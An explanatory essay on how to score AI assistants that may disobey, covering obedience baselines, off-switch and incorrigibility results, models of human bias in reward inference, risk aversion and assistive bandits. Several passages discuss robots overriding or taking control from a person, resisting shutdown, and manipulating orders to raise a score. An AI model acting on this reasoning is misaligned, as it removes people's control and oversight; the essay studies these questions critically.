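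A wrong list of features does more damage. Milli and colleagues gave the maximum likelihood robot between 1 and 20 features. With superfluous features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

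An assistant may disobey an order because it lacks a feature for what the person cares about. Suppose Ana has three investment plans to choose from and orders the second because it avoids tobacco. Her assistant only has a feature for returns, which are highest in the first plan and lowest in the third. It would pick the first plan if it thought she wanted high returns and the third if it thought she wanted low ones. Since no preference about returns would make the second plan her favorite, the assistant treats her order as a mistake however often she repeats it. Adding a feature for tobacco would let it make sense of her order, even if most customers ignore that feature.

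Milli and colleagues use this symptom as a check. The robot first obeys every order for a set period, ten rounds in their simulation. For each of those orders, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had received. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have, provided that dominated orders are rare (the paper has "undominated", evidently a slip). If the share of orders it would have obeyed falls noticeably below one, the robot obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

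The check only catches gaps that make orders look senseless. With ten actions and nine known features drawn at random, each action is best under some set of weights, so a robot with one feature missing would pass. The missing feature matters little if it is one of ten equally important ones, but a great deal if the person cares about it most. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases of the same general model in which errors in the robot's reward function remove its incentive to obey even a shutdown order. He argues for systems that obey such orders under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

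### What the baseline rewards

Obedience is a natural zero for the scale because an assistant that follows every order scores 0 whatever Ana's reward function R is, even if it is the reverse of what the evaluator supposes. The evaluator still needs to know R to calculate any other score. An assistant that doesn't know R can also fall back on obedience, as the robot that fails its check does, but it can't fall back on being an ideal maximiser.

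An autonomy advantage of 0 is equivalent to the person acting alone only if she would have done for herself exactly what she orders. Someone who can't leave her bed, for example, may depend on a robot for meals and medicine. If the robot brings her everything she asks for, its autonomy advantage is 0, even though she couldn't have got them herself.

The baseline also changes when the assistant influences the person's orders. Explaining the plans to Ana raises the average value of her choices from 69 to 80. If she then orders the plan she chose and the assistant obeys, it scores 0, even though its explanation made her 11 points better off on average. An assistant that always takes the best plan scores 31 if it keeps quiet and 20 if it explains the plans first. It could score 80 by persuading her to order the worst plan and then taking the best one anyway. Milli and colleagues' model rules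 this out by assuming that the person's orders depend only on the situation and her preferences, but a company whose product was judged by this score would have reason to try it.

Any disobedience that improves the outcome earns credit, even if the gain is small and the person strongly objects. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) uses a narrower score, modelled on a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic. The assistant can only obey or refuse, and refusing leaves everything as it was. It gains a point for refusing a harmful order and loses a point for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one. Under this score, an assistant that refused Ana's order for the second plan would lose a point even if the first plan suited her better.

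An assistant scored on the harms it prevents can keep earning points by refusing dangerous orders even when the person no longer has a safe route to her goal. Hornig and Mirsky call these situations "safety traps". They argue that optimal behaviour avoids them whenever the goal is reachable from the start, but they assume that the world doesn't change and that the assistant always recognises danger.

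If Ana gives no order, the autonomy advantage is undefined. For example, if her pension provider doubled its charges while she was in hospital and the assistant quietly moved her money, an evaluator would have no instruction to compare that action with. The evaluator could treat her silence as an order to do nothing, but that would again mean choosing a default.

### Taking control

The proof that disobedience is beneficial also supports Armstrong and Mindermann's reply about taking control from an irrational person. The proof requires only that the robot picks the best available action and that obeying is one of its options. Leaving Ana in charge of her pension is also just one option, and it is unlikely to be the best if she makes mistakes. Even without a formal override, a robot that has fully learned θ comes close to taking control, because it does the same thing whatever she orders.

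One possible answer is that the robot should be unsure what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and give a human the chance to switch it off. Suppose an assistant wants to change Ana's pension and thinks the change has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 40 to her and a 20 per cent chance of costing her 60. Going ahead without asking is worth 20 on average. Asking her first is worth 32 if she never errs, because she blocks the change when it is bad. Asking is the better choice as long as she errs less than about 27 per cent of the time. But if the assistant is 98 per cent sure that the change is good, asking is better only if she errs less than about 3 per cent of the time.

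The assistant's uncertainty therefore protects Ana's control least when the assistant has learned the most about her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of a person's preferences will defer to that person only if they are perfectly rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also show that a robot learning from a boundedly rational person's choices will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Designers can't simply keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

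Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can never establish what a person wants is not enough to justify this answer, because asking Ana helps only if she is more likely to approve changes that are better for her. A robot that takes seriously the possibility that she picks what she likes least learns little from her reply.

Milli and colleagues give a more practical reason for restraint. Robots' models of people are almost certainly wrong somewhere, so for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. This is a good reason to leave Ana in charge today, but it weakens as the models improve.

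We could also count control among the things Ana wants. If she values choosing her own pension at more than 31 points, a takeover that raises her from 69 to 100 makes her worse off. If she values it at less than that, or chooses so badly that the takeover gains her more points than choosing is worth to her, the takeover still makes her better off.

A firmer answer is to limit what the assistant may do, however large the expected gain. Collins (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argues that a machine that refuses an order must be able to give considered reasons, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes matching how far a system may disobey to the level of autonomy people have given it. For example, an assistant might be allowed to refuse Ana's order but not to replace it with its own. If it refused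 only the third plan, and she then chose between the other two in her usual proportions, her average would rise from 69 to about 81. That is about 19 points less than the 100 she would get from a correct takeover, but she would keep the choice between the two better plans.

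## Modelling the person's mistakes

Milli and colleagues recommended obedience partly because robots have poor models of people. An evaluator also needs a model of the person, because Ana's behaviour alone can't show what she wants. To infer her goals from her choices, the evaluator has to assume something about her mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the evaluator can mistake help for harm.

Suppose Ana's mistake is short-sightedness, and she considers only the first ten years of each plan. In those years, the first plan brings her 40 of its 100 points, the second 65 of its 70, and the third all 20. If she is also noisily rational with β = 0.02, she picks the plans with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which match her actual choices. An evaluator who thinks she is merely noisy would take 40, 65 and 20 as the full values of the plans. An evaluator who knows she is short-sighted would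 add the later points, but might misjudge how many she overlooks.

| What the evaluator assumes about Ana | Inferred values | Gain from taking the first plan for her | Gain from taking the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 40, 65, 20 | −8.5 | +16.5 |
| Noise, and she overlooks half of the later points | 70, 67.5, 20 | +11.25 | +8.75 |
| Noise, and she overlooks all of them (correct) | 100, 70, 20 | +31 | +1 |

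The evaluator who assumes Ana's mistakes are only noise would reject an assistant that gets her the best plan. The one who thinks she overlooks half of the later points misjudges the size of the gains but still prefers the right assistant. Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated many kinds of bias.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Someone who plans well can work out the value of a situation from the values of the situations that may follow it. For each action, she averages over what might happen next, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of where she would end up. She then takes the action with the highest average:

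V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation, in which P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. A computer can solve it by starting with a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values barely change. Chan and colleagues write each bias as a change to one part of the equation, with a parameter that sets the bias's strength. The table shortens P(s′ | s, a) to P(s′).

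| Bias | Change to the equation | Setting that removes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The maximum becomes an average weighted by exp(β × value) | β → ∞ |
| Short-sightedness | γ is smaller, or the person looks only h steps ahead | True γ, or h → ∞ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | R + γV becomes (R + V) / (1 + kV) | k → 0 |
| Optimism (ω > 0) or pessimism (ω < 0) | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′) exp(ω[R + γV(s′)]) | ω = 0 |
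| Illusion of control | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′)ⁿ | n = 1 |
| Prospect-theory distortion | R becomes log(1 + R) for gains and −c log(1 − R) for losses | None |
| Caring about the best moment, not the total | R + γV becomes the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV | None |

An optimist exaggerates the chance of good outcomes. If an investment is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, an optimist with ω = 0.1 acts as if the good outcome had a 73 per cent chance. Someone with an illusion of control exaggerates the chance of whatever is already likely. With n = 2, they treat an 80 per cent chance as 94 per cent.

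Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky options. In the version Chan and colleagues use, a gain of 100 feels less than twice as good as a gain of 10, and the parameter c sets how much more losses weigh than gains. For example, someone with c = 1 accepts a coin toss that wins 100 or loses 50, while someone with c = 2 refuses it even though it is worth 25 on average.

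Hyperbolic discounting is the usual explanation for why people change their minds as a reward gets closer. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), while exponential discounting gives it γ^t. Behavioural research suggests the hyperbolic form fits people better, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). Suppose Ana can have 70 now or 100 in three months, and k is 0.5 per month. The 100 feels like 40, so she takes the 70. If both payments were a year further off, they would feel like 10.0 and 11.8, and she would wait for the 100. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times.

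The version in the table doesn't reproduce this change of mind. If we apply it repeatedly, a single reward r that is t steps away is worth r/(1 + krt). The reciprocal of that value is 1/r + kt, so delaying two rewards by another step adds the same amount to both reciprocals and never changes which reward is worth more. The simulations by Chan and colleagues therefore cover steep early discounting, but not the inconsistency that makes hyperbolic discounters regret their plans.

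Most work on inferring goals uses a narrower set of models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that none of the three standard models includes hyperbolic discounting or risk aversion. People also make mistakes unrelated to how they plan. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour as a result of imperfect memory. However, it assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, and notes that its memory model is probably too simple for sophisticated agents.

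### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function for certain, and experimenters can't assign biases to volunteers. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. An observer who knew the person's exact bias then used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the 64 reward functions.

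The observer was scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at the start, an observer who learns nothing scores about 4.16, and one who becomes certain of the true one scores 0.

Every bias except the prospect-theory distortion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfect planner. With 30 steps and each bias at its most informative strength, optimism (ω = 3.16) ranked first, followed by the illusion of control (n = 0.1) and noise (β = 10). At n = 0.1 the person actually underestimates her control, since she treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely. At many other strengths, the observer learned less than from a perfect planner.

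A perfect planner always takes the better plan, whether it is better by 10 points or by 30, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. A noisily rational person with β = 0.05 takes the better plan 62 per cent of the time if the difference is 10 points and 82 per cent if it is 30. An observer who knows β can work out the difference from these frequencies.

Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a simulated driving task. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars and placed one of four weights on keeping up speed. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, all four behaved alike, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 for guessing. When they planned three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because the drivers who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

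A more accurate estimate of the driver's goals didn't always lead to a better route. Chan and colleagues also used a second method, which made a single estimate of the goals and found the best route for it. They scored the route from 0, for going straight ahead at constant speed, to 1, for the best possible route. The estimate was most accurate for drivers who planned three steps ahead, but the resulting route scored 0.939, against 0.981 for drivers who planned five steps ahead. They started the method's search from the true goals, so the method might do worse in practice.

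### Wrong models and nearly right ones

The observer in these tests knew the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues instead had the observer treat everyone as noisily rational with β = 10, its inferences became far worse in both the random worlds and the driving task. This damage was much larger than the differences between the biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its original probabilities.

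A wrong model can be worse than none because it makes the observer confident of something false. If it lowers the probability the observer assigns to the true reward function from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91. In one of their examples, a person crosses a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and walks towards it. An observer who thinks she is noisily rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less to her than the top one. The evaluator who saw only noise in Ana's choices made the same mistake about her later pension payments.

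The observer doesn't need a perfect model. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still led to much better inference than assuming noisy rationality. The observer also did better than under that assumption even when it got the form of short-sightedness wrong, for example by assuming that the person discounted later rewards heavily when she actually ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps.

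This is encouraging for an evaluator who knows from other research that people neglect distant pension payments, but someone still has to identify the right type of bias. Chan and colleagues mention that Rohin Shah and others had earlier tried to learn people's biases from data, with very limited benefit.

### Fitting the level of rationality

Log loss measures what an observer believes, but Ana cares about what an assistant does with those beliefs. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures regret, the reward lost by pursuing the inferred goals instead of the true ones. It keeps noisy rationality as the model and tests whether choosing β carefully is enough.

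Ghosal and colleagues considered three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a task, choosing between two ways of doing it, and stopping a robot partway through. People may be better at some of these than others, since it is usually easier to recognise a good route than to steer along one with awkward controls. To find β for each kind, they gave a person a known goal, collected feedback, and picked the β that made the feedback most probable. In simulations, they used four known goals, with five pieces of feedback for each. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β led to much lower regret than the common default of β = 1, and nearly as low as using the true β.

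They also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If a person makes no mistakes, her true goals remain among the best explanations of her behaviour whatever β the observer assumes. If she picks an option d points worse than the best, the probability of that choice under her true goals is at most e^(−βd). When Ana takes the second plan, which is 30 points below the best, this limit is 0.55 for β = 0.02 and 0.05 for β = 0.1. An observer who overestimates β therefore treats her mistakes as strong evidence against her real goals.

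Assuming the wrong β can raise the average regret of the assistant that gave an 80 per cent chance to Ana's plans being worth 100, 70 and 20, and a 20 per cent chance to 60, 80 and 60. Suppose her true β is 0.05, or 20 in Milli and colleagues' notation. If the assistant assumes 0.1, it obeys her order for the second plan, as we saw, and its average regret rises by 2.0 points. If it assumes 0.025, it takes the first plan when she orders the third, although the second would be better. She rarely orders the third plan, so the assistant's average regret rises by only 0.5 points.

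Fitting β also reduced regret for simulated people who were short-sighted or cared only about the best moment, though an observer with an exact model of the bias often did much better. Fitting β didn't help with optimists. The best β for an optimist varied from one goal to another, and when the optimism was extreme, the noisy-rationality model couldn't match the behaviour with any goal.

Noisy rationality matched the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people well, but it matched about equally well whichever goal the observer assumed, so the observer couldn't tell which goal was right. An evaluator who checks only whether a model predicts Ana's choices could miss this problem.

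Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who demonstrated routes on a slippery grid and chose between pairs of routes. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the choices, which people got nearly right anyway. The method requires people to adopt a goal the researchers give them, which is easy in a game but harder when someone is choosing a pension.

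A person may also be more reliable on some questions than on others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for each comparison, using a language model to judge whether the answer the person chose reflects a bias:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(τ − D))),

where D is the judged probability of bias, τ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. One of the biases is the belief that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Someone who avoids this mistake gets a high β even though the question invites it.

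The researchers trained a language model on comparisons in which the biased answer won three times out of four. After training with a varying β, the model gave the unbiased answer to 67.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and less than 2 per cent with a fixed β. The improvement depended on how often the judge detected the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but was at most one point for the four detected less than 55 per cent of the time.

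The researchers generated the biased answers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on real people's mistakes. Lowering β discards biased answers, although Chan and colleagues' results suggest that such answers can be informative if we know the bias. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda question, which has a correct answer, but a weaker one for choices in which people may simply want different things.

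### Changing the person's answers

We could get people to answer in line with the model instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Players lost a point per move and gained one per coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short drives.

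Researchers commonly assume that people comparing two drives prefer the one that earns more points. People might instead prefer the one with lower regret, meaning the one that shows better decisions. These can be different drives, for example if one vehicle collects nearby coins while the other heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet.

The researchers tried to move people towards each of these models in three ways.

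- Showing people the points or the regret of each drive made their answers fit the corresponding model significantly better. This requires knowing the true goal, so it is only a proof of concept.
- Training people to calculate points or regret also worked in the game they had trained on, with ten people per group. In a new game, only the training on points still had a significant effect.
- Changing the question had smaller effects, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards the points model, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

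A closer fit between the model and people's answers didn't always help recover the goal. People trained to count points gave answers that matched the points model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to worse performance than those learned from untrained people's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change people's answers without changing their goals, and they could keep those goals fixed by teaching everyone the rules of the game. A pension adviser who coached Ana to answer differently would have no such way to keep her goals fixed. The coaching might change what she wants, and the evaluator would then score the assistant against goals the adviser had helped create.

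More realistic models can also improve predictions of what people do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined planners that look different distances ahead, in proportions that depend on the situation. They applied this model to recordings of people crossing a simulated road and to data from Lee and others (2024) on people overtaking on a simulated highway. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, the model raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent for 52 pedestrians, and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent for 47 drivers.

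The goals that Kim and colleagues inferred were nevertheless consistent with those from the standard method, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from a better account of how people plan. The result is good evidence that people's foresight is limited and varies, but it doesn't show which of these limits people would want an assistant to correct.

### Whether risk aversion is a mistake

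Chan and colleagues count the prospect-theory distortion as an irrationality, but they note that distorting a reward R by a function f is equivalent to planning perfectly for f(R). Someone who exaggerates losses would therefore make the same choices as someone who really minds them that much, and an assistant that removes the distortion helps the first person but harms the second.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) describes an assistant that treats risk aversion as an error. A simulated person repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from experience how rewarding each one is. She gives losses more weight than gains, is less sensitive to differences between large amounts, and overweights small probabilities. The assistant sees her choices and which of three types of reward she receives, but not what the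 rewards are worth. It infers the distorted values that best explain her choices, reverses the distortion, and picks the option with the highest average value.

Koller and colleagues gave the assistant the exact strength of each bias and ran 300 trials of 300 rounds each. The table shows the average total return.

| | Unbiased learner | Risk-averse person alone | Risk-averse person with assistant |
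|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option pays more on average | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| Safe option pays more on average | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

The assistant raised the return by 2.14 when the risky option paid more, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and significantly lowered it by 2.23 when the safe option paid more (p = 0.012). Koller and colleagues present the assistant's closeness to the unbiased learner as a success in both settings, but even judged by return alone, correcting the bias left the person worse off than acting alone when the safe option paid more.

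If risk aversion is a preference rather than a mistake, the return is the wrong measure of an assistant's help. Suppose Ana can take 60 for certain or toss a coin for 150 or nothing, and she takes the 60. An assistant that makes her toss the coin raises her average return by 15, to 75. But if she values an amount of money at its square root, perhaps because the first 60 pays her rent, the coin toss is worth only as much to her as a certain 37.5. The assistant has then left her worse off by the equivalent of 22.5.

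An evaluator could treat the parts of risk aversion separately. If Ana thinks that a 1 per cent chance is a 5 per cent chance, she has a false belief that she would probably want corrected. If she needs the first 60 more than the next 90, she has made no mistake. Giving extra weight to losses is harder to classify. It may be reasonable if losses will hurt her that much, but a mistake if she only expects them to. Koller and colleagues' assistant reverses all three at once, so it would override Ana's good reasons along with her errors.

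### Expressed regret as evidence

Ana might tell us herself which of her choices were mistakes. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong develops the normative assumption mentioned earlier, that the regret people feel and express is evidence of what they want. Regret here means the everyday feeling, not the shortfall from the best attainable value.

In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone and then says whether they are happy with the gift. They say that they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. Armstrong gives their reward function four weights, which we can call a, b, c and d:

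- a is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone.
- b is how much they value saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- c is how much extra they value saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- d is how much extra they value saying "happy" after getting the iPhone.

If they are fully rational, we can infer from their words that b + c ≥ 0 and b + d ≤ 0. If they are fully anti-rational, always choosing what they value least, both inequalities reverse. We learn nothing about a in either case, because they had no control over the gift. So at least four kinds of person would say the same things.

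| Prefers | Wants to | Plans | After assuming that the regret is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Tell the truth | Rationally | Still possible |
| iPhone | Mislead | Rationally | Ruled out |
| Sword | Mislead | Anti-rationally | Still possible |
| iPhone | Tell the truth | Anti-rationally | Ruled out |

If we assume the regret is genuine, then a ≥ 0, so the person prefers the sword. But we still don't know whether they are rational, because they might have wanted to lie about liking the sword and failed completely.

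Armstrong suggests also watching what people do to get the gift. If they try to get the sword and then say they like it, they are probably rational. They could still be rational about getting gifts but anti-rational about describing them, or the reverse. Those explanations are more complex, so a preference for simple explanations would count against them over many variations of the experiment.

But expressed regret isn't always genuine. Someone who receives an iPhone from a beloved but formal relative may say they are delighted even if they aren't. To allow for this, we need to describe when to believe people, and Armstrong concedes that the description would be complicated. It would then be hard to use simplicity to separate biases from real preferences. He also warns that relying on regret alone could produce an AI that merely minimises regret, and one reader pointed out that some people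 might regret every choice.

Regret also depends on luck. If Ana tosses the coin and gets nothing, she may regret it even if tossing was the right choice. She may also regret taking the 60 if she then learns that she would have won. An evaluator who counted these regretted choices as mistakes would classify her risk aversion as an error or a preference depending on how the coin fell.

Armstrong suggests asking people when their own regret, or other people's, is likely to be genuine. For example, Ana could say whether she would refuse the coin toss again knowing only what she knew at the time. Her answer would be better evidence than her disappointment, but believing it would require another normative assumption.

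## Helping over many rounds: the best the pair could do

So far, Ana has made choices based on goals she already had, even if she pursued them badly. But people often learn what they like only by trying it, and until then their choices are a poor guide to their tastes. An assistant that helps someone over many rounds can influence what she learns. Comparing the pair with an ideal maximiser is then especially harsh, because neither of them knows enough at the start to act ideally.

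### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modelled a person who is still learning. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. In the assistive version, the human asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another one. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave, but the robot never sees the reward, so it can learn only from the human's requests. Koller and colleagues later adapted this version for risk-averse people.

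The team's regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ_t (μ\* − μ_{a_t}) = Σ_k (μ\* − μ_k) T_k,

where μ_k is the average reward of arm k, μ\* that of the best arm, a_t the arm the robot pulls in round t, and T_k the number of times it pulls arm k. The baseline is therefore a player who knows the best arm from the start. No learner can match that. Even the best strategies have a regret that grows with the logarithm of T, so a more realistic aim is consistency, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

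Consistency is easy to achieve if the human already knows which arm is best and only sometimes asks for the wrong one. The robot can pull whichever arm she has requested most often. If she asks for the better of two arms 64 per cent of the time, the expected total regret is at most 25 times the difference between the arms' average rewards, however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose Ana's usual lunch is always worth 0.5 to her, while a new dish is worth 1 on 70 per cent of days and nothing on the others. She asks for whichever has the better average so far. If she first tries the new dish on a bad day, she asks for the usual from then on. A robot that serves her most frequent request, and settles ties by her latest one, never brings the new dish again. She never learns that the new dish is better on average, and she loses an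 average of 0.2 per lunch.

Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can make the pair consistent if the human asks most often for the arm with the best average so far. In some rounds, at longer and longer intervals, the robot pulls each arm regardless of what she requests. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm she has requested most. It might bring Ana the new dish on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, until her average for it rises above 0.5 and she starts asking for it. On each of those days, the robot disobeys her and gives her what she then estimates is a worse lunch. An evaluator who scored each day separately would mark the robot down for the experiments that improve her later lunches.

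Experiments are no use if Ana's requests don't reflect their results. Chan and colleagues express this necessary condition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much her requests reduce the uncertainty about which arm is best. Suppose all N arms are equally likely to be the best. For the robot to choose wrongly in round t with probability at most f, her requests up to then must carry at least

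(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about the best arm. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 2.6 bits. Her requests must also carry at least this much information about the rewards she has received.

### Better alone, worse together

Someone who does well alone may reveal little to a robot. Suppose one of two dishes pleases a diner on 80 per cent of days and the other on 40 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance that the dish with the better reputation is the one that pleases more often. A stubborn diner always orders the dish with the better reputation. A fickle diner orders the same dish again after a good day and switches after a bad one.

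| | Share of good days alone | Share of good days with the best robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn diner | 76% | 76% |
| Fickle diner, in the long run | 70% | Approaches 80% |

The robot learns nothing from the stubborn diner's orders, so it can only keep serving the dish with the better reputation. The fickle diner's orders show whether each lunch was good, so a robot that knows her habit can count the good days and work out which dish is better. Chan and colleagues prove that, when every reward is 0 or 1, a robot helping someone with this habit can achieve the lowest regret possible for any bandit player, even though her regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds if she chose alone.

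An experiment tested this with simulated people who had 50 rounds and four arms. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise nothing. The experiment measured how much a neural network, trained to act as the robot for each kind of learner, changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the method in the top row | Robot assumes she knows the best arm but sometimes slips |
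|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human behaviour | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal method | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Alone, the Gittins learner had a regret of 3.2, against about 7.2 for the learner who switched after losses. With the robot, the Gittins learner's regret rose to about 3.9, while the other learner's fell to about 3.5. A perfect robot would have copied the Gittins learner's requests, and Chan and colleagues attribute the increase to imperfect training. Across 12 strategies, however, people whose first five requests revealed more about the best arm had lower regret with the robot (a correlation of −0.82).

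A robot that mistook a learner for someone who already knew the best arm did harm in four of the five cases. But the robot didn't always need an exact model of the learner. A robot trained for the first kind of learner in the table helped all four imperfect learners. In a variant where the robot could pull an arm itself or let the human choose, it learned to try the arms for her first, then watch her choices, and finally pull the best arm itself.

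These results depend on simple simulated strategies, and nobody knows how closely real people follow any of them, but they do show why the baseline matters. Regret in the assisted switching case was 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the near-optimal learner achieved, so there was almost no room for improvement. Using zero as the baseline would make that room look considerable.

### The best joint policy in hindsight

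Assistance regret uses what the pair could have achieved together as its baseline. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human knows what she wants, but it may change from round to round. She sees her preference θ_t and acts, and the assistant responds to her action without seeing the preference. Unlike Chan and colleagues' robot, the assistant then learns the reward. After T rounds, the assistance regret is

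α max Σ_t r(π_H\*, π_A\*; θ_t) − Σ_t r(π_H^t, π_A^t; θ_t),

where r is the reward, π_H^t and π_A^t are the policies the pair used in round t, and the maximum is over every fixed pair of policies π_H\* and π_A\*. The factor α is 1 if we compare the pair with the whole of the best joint result, and smaller if we ask for only part of it.

Suppose that over 90 mornings Ana wants tea, coffee and juice 30 times each, but has only two buttons. The best fixed arrangement can serve only two of the drinks reliably, so it succeeds 60 times. If Ana and her assistant succeed 54 times, their regret is 36 against a perfect score but only 6 against the best joint policy. The other 30 come from the lack of a third button, which the assistant couldn't have made up for.

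This baseline still counts Ana's mistakes against the pair. If she presses the wrong button on a fifth of the mornings when she wants tea or coffee, and presses at random when she wants juice, even the best possible assistant succeeds only 48 times, so it has a regret of 12, all due to her mistakes. Using the assistant's best response to Ana as the baseline would exclude her mistakes from the regret.

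The baseline also rises when the interface improves. If a designer adds a third button and the pair's successes go up from 54 to 66, Ana is better off, but the regret rises from 6 to 24 because the best fixed arrangement could now succeed every time. A pair can also beat the best fixed arrangement. If Ana wants no juice in the first 45 mornings and no tea in the last 45, a pair that changes the meaning of a button halfway through could succeed all 90 times, giving a regret of −30.

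### Why the guarantee stops at 63 per cent

Finding the best joint policy can take far too long. The drinks example has only 72 pairs of policies, but a problem with 20 preferences, 10 signals and 20 possible responses has about 10³³. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their methods run in reasonable time, and the average regret against this lower target shrinks towards zero.

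The 63 per cent figure comes from the problem of covering as much as possible with a few choices. Suppose an assistant can serve 100 different meals, each suiting some of Ana's moods, and she has five buttons. The best pair must find the five meals that together suit the most moods. A simple method is to pick the meal that suits the most moods, then repeatedly add the one that suits the most remaining moods. Each pick closes at least a fifth of the gap to the best possible total, so after five picks the method falls short of that total by at most 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With more buttons, this maximum shortfall approaches 1/e, or 37 per cent, so the method always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best total.

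Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing a better fraction for this covering problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no fast method can do it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such covering problem into an assistance game. A fast learning method with a better guarantee for the game would therefore also guarantee a better fraction for the covering problem, so there is probably no such method.

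The guarantee is quite weak in the drinks example. It ensures only about 38 successes (63 per cent of 60), while an assistant that ignored the buttons and always brought tea would succeed 30 times. In a game this small, a computer could find the best pair by checking all 72. For large games, an evaluator usually can't calculate the baseline exactly, so the score may have to be an estimate.

With the paper's more general method, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The human changes her plan about √T times, and the assistant has to relearn after each change. If the rounds divide into p stretches with a fixed plan in each, a good learner's regret grows as √(Tp), which gives T^(3/4) when p is √T. If the human and assistant agree on a code beforehand, she can announce each new plan, and the rate improves to about T^(1/2), which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.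 Halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 4 times as many at the faster one.

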